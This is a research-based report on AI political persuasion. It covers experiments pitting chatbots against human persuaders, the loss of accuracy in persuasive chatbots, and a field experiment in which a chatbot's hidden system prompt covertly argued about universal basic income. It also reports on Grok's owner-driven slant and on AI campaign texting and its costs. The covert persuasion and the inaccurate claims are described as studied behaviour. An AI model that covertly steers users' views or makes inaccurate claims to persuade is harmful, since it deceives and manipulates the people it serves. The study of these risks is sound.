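| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

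The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best performers won up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. No individual layperson, tournament winner or debater had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

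The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The difference was then 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

A text message is usually closer to 54 words than to 294, so an AI agent that texts voters for a campaign may lose much of the advantage these experiments found. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so a fast agent writing short messages might do better than the slowed one. Even the slowed AI matched champion debaters, and few campaigns have volunteers that skilled.

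### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of checkable factual claims it fits into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

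Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the AI had to write less, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots discussing candidates were less persuasive when told to avoid facts and evidence. The difference between the two sides' groups fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland.

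Chen, Kalla and Le found less support for the idea that facts persuade. Fact-heavy instructions had no overall benefit in their study. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. They suspect that forbidding a chatbot to use facts makes it worse in general, in which case the Canadian and Polish results would overstate the importance of facts.

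Some of the conflict may come from measurement. Rating how prominently a chatbot cites evidence is different from counting its claims, and people who are already changing their minds may prompt a chatbot to suggest an action. The chatbots in the American experiments also wrote only 600 to 750 words in a typical conversation, well under half the length of six 294-word replies. None of these experiments varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. It seems fairly safe to say that volume gives AI its advantage over people in text, but a campaign would have to test whether more facts would improve its own agent.

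### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims that the chatbots made, and it rated 81% of them accurate. They had first compared the model's judgements with those of professional fact-checkers. The settings that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions.

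The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. More likely, a chatbot makes false claims because it runs out of good ones when trying to produce many. If so, a campaign with enough true material could insist on accuracy without necessarily losing much persuasive power.

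Voters are unlikely to force a campaign to be truthful. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that in the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Those chatbots had instructions to be truthful, so a campaign could spread false claims without intending to.

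### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their human-against-AI experiments, and 2,782 of them gave their opinions on the same policies. For most, about ten months had passed since they took part.

| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% interval at follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
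| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

This comparison is with the control group, so it avoids the weakness in the one-month figure from the American election. About 14% of the AI's effect remained. That is small, but it is evidence that participants had not simply given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since few would continue doing so for most of a year.

About 5% of the human persuaders' effect remained, which is consistent with none remaining. The AI's effect didn't fade faster than theirs, even though its long, quick messages gave people little time to think of objections.

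Together with the one-month results, these figures suggest that more than half of the shift in opinion fades in the first month and most of the rest over the following seasons. A campaign that talks to voters in January would probably see little effect left by November. Waiting until October would preserve more of it, but human canvassing stopped working at that point in the campaign.

### How much personalisation adds

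Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring a chatbot's case to each participant made it only slightly more persuasive, though fears about AI persuasion often centre on such tailoring. They tested three methods. In the simplest, the chatbot received the participant's opening opinion and the reasons for it. For the other two, the researchers trained models on data that also included age, gender, party and ideology. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a fifth of what the fact-heavy instructions added, and no method added more than one point.

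Other experiments had mostly similar results. In Poland, where the difference was 9.9 points, a chatbot that did not personalise its arguments did about 1.6 points worse, which is well within the range of chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Only the interaction result conflicts with the much larger British experiments.

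The best-known evidence on the other side is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which found that GPT-4, when given its opponent's demographic details, had 81.2% higher odds of persuasion than human debaters. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this figure as the effect of personalisation, but it also includes any advantage GPT-4 had over human debaters even without those details.

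Tailoring a message with wrong personal data can also make it less persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the reader did better than generic ones in one of two experiments, while appeals tailored to a different sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. Campaigns run this risk because their voter files contain many guesses about people's religion, income and opinions.

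One reason for the small gains may be that a conversation is already personal. A chatbot that knows nothing about someone still answers the objection they just typed. This explanation doesn't apply to choosing whom to contact, which is what seemed to work for Working America.

### From paid conversations to votes

Randomized experiments in several countries, with many models, have repeatedly found that AI conversations have immediate effects on people's views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also found a shift of 0.36 standard deviations after a single open conversation about universal basic income. It is unclear how these effects carry over to voters who have not agreed to take part.

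Paying participants guaranteed that they were exposed to the AI, but it doesn't fully explain why they engaged with it. In the 2025 British experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average. Still, these were people who take surveys for money and had agreed to have a conversation. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside experiments "it's going to be very hard to persuade people even to engage". Chen, Kalla and colleagues' Meta advertisement had a response rate of under 1%, which suggests he is right.

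The people who do reply may also be harder or easier to persuade than the participants were. In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among Canadians who trusted AI and smaller ones among older Poles. A campaign's chatbot would also be obviously partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when participants had reason to think it partisan. Unlike voters in a contested race, participants in these experiments also heard no reply from the other side.

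Most of the large effects are on people's opinions about policies rather than on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested behaviour such as signing petitions, and a fourth experiment in the 2026 British series tested donations, but neither measured votes for candidates. Among the experiments here, only those by Lin and colleagues asked about candidates, and they recorded what people said they would do.

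In the US, Harris's share of stated votes differed by 3.1 points between the two chatbots' groups and Trump's by 2.2, so the margin between the candidates differed by 5.3 points. Attributing half of that to each chatbot gives about 2.6 net votes per 100 conversations. If between a third and a half of the effect lasts until election day and 60% of the people vote, 10,000 conversations would produce roughly 50 to 80 net votes. The invented example in the first section assumed a 4-point effect and got 240 net votes from the same number of conversations.

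If the effects were as large as those in Canada, the same assumptions would give about 180 to 270 net votes, though Lin and colleagues did not measure how long the Canadian effects lasted.

Working America's human canvassers had an immediate effect of 5.9 points in Ohio at the same stage of the 2016 campaign, though it later faded. That was larger than the effect of either American chatbot on stated vote, but the Ohio figure also reflects opinions of the candidates.

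## What happens when a chatbot persuades in everyday use

The large effects in the previous section came from conversations that researchers had arranged. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as planning a trip or writing an email, and politics seldom comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (November 2026), reports a field experiment in which an everyday chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade.

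Their main concern was that a company might use its own chatbot to influence the people who rely on it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were hard to miss, but later changes were less obvious. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. FlowingData (2025) reports that by July 2025 xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that Musk called one answer an "idiotic response", and that by the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates, one of his frequent themes, as the greatest risk. An owner can clearly change what a chatbot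 writes, but the Times did not test whether users' opinions changed as a result.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. Those who already used AI could bring a file from their usual chatbot describing their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do tasks on the platform, such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to it. Average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

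The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot.
- 1,422 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

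The covert version differed only in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. The added text told the model to work in one or two sentences for or against UBI when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance. Politicians have said little about it, so many Americans have no firm opinion on it. It is also relevant to everyday questions about work and money, so a chatbot has more chances to bring it up than it would gun policy or immigration. AI companies also have a plausible interest in UBI, because some people in the industry see it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

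### How rarely the chatbot found an opening

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page. All three groups got these features, so the comparison between them remained fair. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI at least once to 60% of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

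Even with this help, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. It did so in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for UBI and 1.8 when arguing against it. The arguments against UBI were also weaker, since many acknowledged its benefits before expressing doubt.

Most users of a commercial chatbot would probably give it fewer chances to persuade them than the study's participants did. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and the researchers had redesigned the home page to steer some of those conversations towards the economy.

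### Eight covert weeks against one open conversation

Covert persuasion moved views on UBI by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued, with an interval from just below zero to 0.069. This intent-to-treat effect includes the 40% who never encountered the subject. It equals about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, as small as the average ad's effect on candidate ratings in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues. In seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, the researchers detected no effect and saw no sign of one building.

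The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the weeks of covert persuasion. To express both results as votes, Velez and colleagues treated a question about payments of $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal and counted neutral answers as votes against it. On that measure, the weeks of covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

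The timing favours the open conversation, because participants answered questions about UBI immediately after it but weeks after some of the covert arguments. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of each effect lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

### Why rare exposure explains only part of the gap

The covert effect may have been small because many people never received the message. If that were the only reason, those who did receive it would have moved about as far as people in the open conversation.

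Exposed users probably differed from the rest to begin with, so the researchers estimated the effect of exposure by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the increase in exposure that the covert instruction caused. Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, or 0.068 with unrounded figures. The method assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the chatbot argue its assigned side.

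An effect of 0.068 is twice the original estimate but less than a fifth of 0.36. Rare exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. Decay may explain some of the rest. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people who, within 24 hours of the final survey, had a conversation that offered an opening for UBI.

| Covert or open persuasion | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
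| --- | --- |
| Covert, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Covert, people with whom the chatbot argued its side | 0.068 |
| Covert, the same estimate for people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Open, measured straight after the conversation | 0.36 |

The figure in each row is two to three times the one above it. If the third row is right, decay roughly halved the covert effect, and something else made even a recent covert argument much weaker than an open one. The third row is the least certain because it covers only about a quarter of respondents, whom the researchers selected after seeing the data, based on the respondents' behaviour, and because an opening did not always lead to an argument.

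The remaining difference probably comes from how little the chatbot wrote about UBI in covert conversations. Its sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation. A user asking about a household budget also had little reason to think much about a passing remark on national policy, or to raise an objection that the chatbot could answer.

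Repeating the aside did not seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. Both averages are low, so this is weak evidence about the effect of twenty such conversations.

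The platform ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an alternative. Both models were persuasive in a separate survey experiment, where single conversations about universal basic income moved views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

Covert persuasion also worked better when the subject was what people had come to discuss. Before the UBI phase, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. The chatbot covertly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The covert argument moved views by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, about nine weeks after the instruction ended. The comparison with UBI is loose because the topics differ, but it suggests that hiding the aim matters less than whether the user wants to talk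 about the subject.

### What users noticed

Participants did not know which version they had, but the covert group was somewhat more suspicious than the control group. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.14 points less willing to keep using it.

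Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers, but their evidence is modest. Trust in the platform did not detectably fall, and the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. However, the researchers paid everyone to keep using the chatbot, which gave dissatisfied users a reason to stay that ordinary customers lack. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive content, which may have made them more alert than most people.

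If an owner made a chatbot argue more forcefully to get a larger effect, users would probably like it less and outside auditors could probably catch it more easily. Open persuasion raised people's ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for covert persuasion. The researchers also generated replies to covert users' opening messages under the open instruction, then scored both sets with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The covert replies scored higher in 67% of pairs.

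### How often people bring up elections

A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when the user raises politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, asked Claude for strategic voting options in the 2026 mayoral primary, hoping to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another challenger. A chatbot owner who favoured a candidate in that race could have had the chatbot promote that candidate in its answer, instead of slipping an aside into an unrelated conversation.

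Estimates of how common such conversations are range from a fraction of a percent to nearly a fifth, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) classified 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses Anthropic's published data for April and May 2026. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations that users had made public or agreed to release. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises figures from two collections of queries, presented by Jonathan Nagler of New York University. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026)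 describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, late September | US Claude conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, late September | US Claude conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | US Claude conversations about elections or voting | Over 5% |
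| *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* | US Claude conversations mainly about politics | About 0.5% |
| Velez and colleagues | Conversations on their platform about the midterms | 0.74% |
| Zu | Conversations about government in a broad sense | 3.9% |
| Nagler, in Bode and Groome | Political queries to Grok and ChatGPT | 5–18% |
| Van Green | US adults using chatbots for election information | 8% |

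Pew's 8% and Anthropic's 0.51% can both be right, because Pew counted people while Anthropic, like most of the others, counted conversations. If 100 people each hold 200 conversations and each asks about the election in one of them, all 100 have used a chatbot for election information, but only 0.5% of the conversations are about the election.

The figures depend just as much on definitions. Two of the Claude figures differ tenfold because one covers conversations whose main subject was politics and the other covers any that touched on politics, policy or social issues. Zu's definition is also wide enough to include complaints to government agencies and questions about benefits.

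The users differ too. Nagler's ChatGPT data come from people who agreed to release their conversations, and Grok is built into X, a social network full of political argument, which may explain his high figures. Only about 4% of American adults use Claude in a given week, according to an Epoch AI survey, so its users may not be typical either.

Most people who bring up elections with a chatbot want facts. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of the 250,000 September conversations, or roughly 25. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of those users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. A chatbot's owner could also slant answers to people who only ask where the candidates stand, so the owner has more opportunities to influence voters than there are requests for advice.

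Velez and colleagues cite the 0.51% as evidence that chatbots have few chances to persuade voters. That was reasonable for late September, but the share rose about tenfold by Election Day, when any effect would have had almost no time to fade. They also argue that people who raise politics tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. This is probably true of a Senate race, but Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where even an engaged voter may know little about the choices.

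### What carries over to a campaign

The owner of a popular chatbot already has people's attention but has to wait for a suitable subject to come up. A campaign that texts voters can have its agent mention the election in the first message, so the 3.4% figure doesn't directly apply to it. But the agent has to get a reply from someone who wasn't planning to talk to anyone.

Once a voter replies and keeps talking, the conversation is more like the open one in this experiment than the covert one, because the campaign can argue at length and has no reason to hide its purpose. But the people in the open conversation had spent three months on the platform and were completing a survey for $10, so the effect on a stranger answering a text is likely to be smaller than 0.36 standard deviations. The effect on views of a candidate in a well-known race would presumably be smaller still, as it was in the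 American election experiment by Lin and colleagues.

Many text exchanges will also be short. A voter who replies once and reads one answer has seen perhaps 50 words, about as many as a covert mention of UBI contained. Those words may persuade more than the covert mentions did, because they concern the subject of the exchange. Still, a campaign that counts every reply as a persuasive conversation will probably overestimate how many votes it has gained.

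Suspicion also affects AI companies and campaigns differently. A company that annoys its users risks losing revenue from them for years, whereas a campaign closes after election day and may care little if people dislike its agent, unless they hold that against the candidate.

A campaign could also try to influence the conversations voters start with ordinary chatbots by publishing material for those chatbots to find and repeat. Velez and colleagues did not test this, but they think biased sources could have larger effects than their covert instruction did. Like a chatbot's owner, the campaign would reach users who had asked the question themselves, but it would not control the answer.

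### Small effects on very many people

Velez and colleagues list some limitations that made persuasion harder than normal and several that made it easier. Persuasion was easier because they tested one issue with weak party ties, on which both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and because they paid people to use a platform designed to encourage conversations about the economy. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

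Other design choices probably made the effect smaller. The researchers deliberately used a restrained prompt and did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could. Participants had only four weeks to get used to the chatbot before the experiment, while some people have used theirs for years. A company could also favour one party across many topics, which would create far more opportunities to persuade users than UBI did, though it would also give auditors more to find.

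The researchers add that even effects this small could matter in a close election. A chatbot's owner can reach every user by changing one system prompt, at almost no extra cost. If a million users vote on a ballot measure and covert persuasion moves support by the 1 point estimated for UBI, that changes 10,000 votes, or 20,000 net votes if all of them would otherwise have gone to the other side. The interval around that estimate runs from a loss of 32,000 net votes to a gain of 74,000, so an owner could not count on helping the side it favoured.

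## What AI texting delivers for its cost

Unlike a chatbot's owner, a campaign has to pay to bring each voter into a conversation. In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with video advertising. The chatbot is cheaper only because they assumed video ads were far less persuasive than their own panel of experts expected.

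### From the price of a conversation to the price of a vote

The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of a conversation divided by the share of people it persuades. Chen and colleagues used 5% for that share because their conversations about in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants still had an effect of roughly 5 points after five weeks. At that rate, persuading one voter takes 20 conversations and costs 20 times as much as a single conversation.

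The researchers measured the cost per conversation for three ways of recruiting people. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot without pay. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. Each of those cost $3.63 in advertising and about 5 cents to run the model. In March they offered people a dollar to take part, which lowered the cost to $2.64. On Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, the cost was $2.39.

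Only 5 cents of the $3.68 went to AI. If the model had been free to run, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen from $74 to $73. An AI agent saves a campaign the wages of the people who would otherwise write the replies, but it doesn't lower the cost of reaching voters.

These prices favor the chatbot. Of the 248 people who started the paid version, 59% wrote nothing, and the $2.64 figure counts anyone who wrote at least one message. Participants in the survey experiments typically wrote four messages. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two raises the price of a persuaded voter from $53 to $73. A "persuaded voter" here is also only someone who now supports a tuition policy. If 60% of them vote, the range of $48 to $74 becomes $80 to $123 per vote, and a vote for a candidate would presumably cost more.

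However, the paper's appendix puts the five-week effect on the tuition question at about 7 points, which would lower every price, including the video's, by more than a quarter.

### How many votes the money could buy

Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States. Persuading 5% of them would give 5,500 votes nationwide, or about 13 per House district if spread evenly.

Meta has a much larger audience. Showing the ad to 130 million people, roughly half of American adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes at the paid trial's response rate of just under 1%. That is about 130 votes per House district, and the national campaign would cost around $4 million. Chen and colleagues think 57,000 may be an upper limit, because a university ran the ads and people respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

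They conclude that video is much easier to scale, but their own assumptions give video and the chatbot ad nearly the same number of votes per person reached. YouTube estimated that a month of unskippable ads would reach 42 million people, which they calculate would yield 21,000 votes, or 500 per million viewers. The chatbot ad would yield about 440 per million people who see it. Video would scale much better only if it worked better than they assumed.

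### The discount on the video

Chen and colleagues reduced their estimate of the video's effect before calculating the cost of that effect, because people on YouTube, unlike their participants, can look away. Their experts' median estimate was that 14% of the effect would remain, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate, 1%.

At 1%, a lasting effect of 5 points shrinks to 0.05 points, or one persuaded person per 2,000 views. Campaign practitioners said a thousand views cost about $50 in the 2024 election, so persuading one person would cost about $100. At the median answer of 14%, the effect is 0.7 points, or one persuaded person per 143 views, and the cost per person falls to about $7.

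The $50 is also a high estimate. In Google's data, a thousand views cost $2.70 to $8.10, although prices rise close to an election. At those prices, the video is cheaper than any of the chatbots even if it keeps only 1% of its effect.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Share of the survey effect kept | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
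| Chatbot, Meta ad with $1 payment | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad without payment | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Video, practitioners' price | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Video, practitioners' price | $0.05 | 14% | $7 |
| Video, Google's price | $0.003–0.008 | 1% | $5–16 |

Chen and colleagues did not discount the chatbot's effect. They acknowledge that they may have overstated it, since the people they recruited on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those who came through Meta. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, each persuaded voter would cost between $340 and $530.

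The chatbot probably deserves a smaller discount than the YouTube ad, because someone who types an answer to a chatbot is paying attention, while someone with an ad on their screen may not be. Chen and colleagues also had reasons to doubt their experts, since practitioners tend to overrate persuasion and field experiments on real campaigns have often found effects close to zero. But doorstep canvassing also gets people's attention, and its effects in field experiments have often been close to zero too, so attention alone can't justify applying no discount.

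At the practitioners' price, the video persuades people more cheaply than any of the three chatbots if it keeps at least a little over 2% of its effect. Video advertising therefore looks like the cheaper way to persuade someone, though both discounts are very uncertain.

Results from newer models give no reason to think that persuading a voter by chatbot has become cheaper. Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 comparison that chatbots had pulled ahead of campaign videos, but on in-state tuition the gap opened because the video did worse. Its effect dropped from 19.1 points in the 2025 paper to 13.5, while the newer chatbots only matched the 20.3 points of an older Claude model. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect rose only from 12.5 to 13.6 points. The two papers' samples differed, so this isn't a clean comparison.

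### A million texts in Wisconsin

In the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, according to Defend Our Courts figures reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

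That is a response rate of about 0.9%, almost the same as the share of Meta users who wrote two messages for a dollar.

Lin and colleagues found that, among Americans who were not already planning to vote for the chatbot's candidate, one in 25 changed their vote. If the people who responded did so at the same rate, 400 of them would have changed their vote. If only a third of the effect remained after a month, as in the same experiment, about 130 would still be persuaded. Deseret News reports that the conversations took place over less than three weeks, so less of the effect would have faded by election day, and the number is probably between 130 and 400.

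"Over 10,000" is a minimum, and the count depends on what qualifies as a conversation. If the true number were twice as high, the range would be about 270 to 800.

Taylor won by 905,490 votes to 600,256, a margin of about 305,000. The 400 people could have added at most 800 votes to that margin, and only if they all voted and would all otherwise have voted for her opponent, Maria Lazar. At the same rate, the agent would have needed about 3.8 million conversations with Lazar's supporters to produce the whole margin, but only about 1.5 million people voted in the state.

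The 4% could be too low, because few voters know much about judicial candidates and messages tend to work better on unfamiliar subjects. But if the agent had persuaded one in five of the 10,000, it would have gained at most 4,000 net votes. Even if all of them had switched from Lazar, the gain would have been 20,000.

It could also be too high, since some people who responded may only have asked where to vote or told the agent to leave them alone.

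The election result can't show whether the texts helped. Neither Wisconsin Public Radio nor Deseret News reports a control group, and Taylor had other advantages. FOX6 News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2026) reports that she raised five times as much as Lazar in a race with less than $10 million of total spending.

### The price of each text

The Wisconsin proportions also give a rough cost for persuasion by text. At one person persuaded per 2,750 texts, each cent that a campaign pays per text adds $27.50 to the cost of persuading a voter. If a third of the effect remains after a month, each cent adds about $83 per voter still persuaded. A campaign would have to pay less than one cent per text, including the vendor's fee, to match the $48 to $74 that Chen and colleagues estimated for a lasting effect.

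Much of that difference comes from the subject of the conversations. They assume that one conversation in 20 leaves a lasting change of opinion on tuition fees, but the effect on a presidential vote is closer to one in 75 after a month. At their rate of 5%, each cent per text would add only $22.

AI does save labour. Thomas Carroll writes in *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies* that even a small percentage of replies can mean thousands of incoming messages in a short time. Carroll runs Convos and sells a remedy for this, but the arithmetic supports his claim. In the British experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. At that length, ten thousand conversations would take people about 2,300 hours and cost about $47,000 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The AI would cost $500 at the 5 cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues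 paid. Text exchanges may be shorter, and a volunteer can handle several at once, so the real saving is probably smaller.

That saving helps a well-funded group but doesn't change the race much. Subtext, whose texting system carries the IONCandidate agent, advertises it as a way for super PACs to move money from overhead to media. A campaign without staff or volunteers gains more, because it could not otherwise have afforded to answer 10,000 people in three weeks.

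### Vendors' reply rates

Vendors quote higher reply rates than Wisconsin's. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that about 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He said some people talk to the agent for hours.

In the same interview he said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The two claims are consistent if he counts only long exchanges as conversations. A response rate of 5–10% would mean 125,000 to 250,000 replies, and 10–20% of those would be 12,500 to 50,000. The firm may also have texted the same people several times, in which case a larger share of them replied than the totals suggest.

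The 1% figure is safer for estimating votes because a single reply is not much of a conversation. But a higher rate would not have changed the Wisconsin result. If 10% of the list had responded and the agent had persuaded 4% of those people, that would have been 4,400 people and at most 8,800 net votes, about 3% of the margin.

Reply rates are also far from certain to hold up. Political texts have become so common that many people ignore them, and Apple and other companies now filter some out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five a day and could not tell who had sent them. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. She thinks they can still help with turnout, but that AI is a poor way to "rescue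 channels that people already hate".

Cheap agents could make this worse. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than a hundred in 2026, and had reached about half that by July. A vendor's first clients text people who have rarely encountered an AI agent. If most campaigns adopt one, they will compete for the same few people willing to reply, and the early rates will probably fall.

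### What voters think of it

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how people judge being contacted by an AI, whereas most research on AI persuasion measures whether people change their minds. They gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom a description of a campaign's outreach on an issue that each person considered important. They randomly varied whether the description said the contact would inform or persuade, and whether it would come from a human campaigner or a chatbot.

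People in both countries judged AI outreach more harshly than human outreach. They found it less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They rated openly persuasive outreach worse than informational outreach on the same five measures.

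The researchers did not find the same penalty for AI when they asked whether people would be willing to take part. People can apparently disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still be about as willing to talk to it as to a person. That fits a claim by Convos' other founder, Andrew Missey, who told Campaigns & Elections that some recipients are reluctant to text with an AI, but others reply more and have longer conversations when they know it is one. His evidence is anecdotal, and he has a product to sell. In Britain, people were less willing to take part when the campaign said it wanted to persuade them.

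Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description, so their results don't show how people behave when they get a text. But most voters who know about AI outreach will have heard of it from the news or received a text they never answered, and a description is a reasonable stand-in for that. The Wisconsin texts identified the sender as a virtual assistant but presented it as a source of answers, which these results suggest is the less offensive way to use one.

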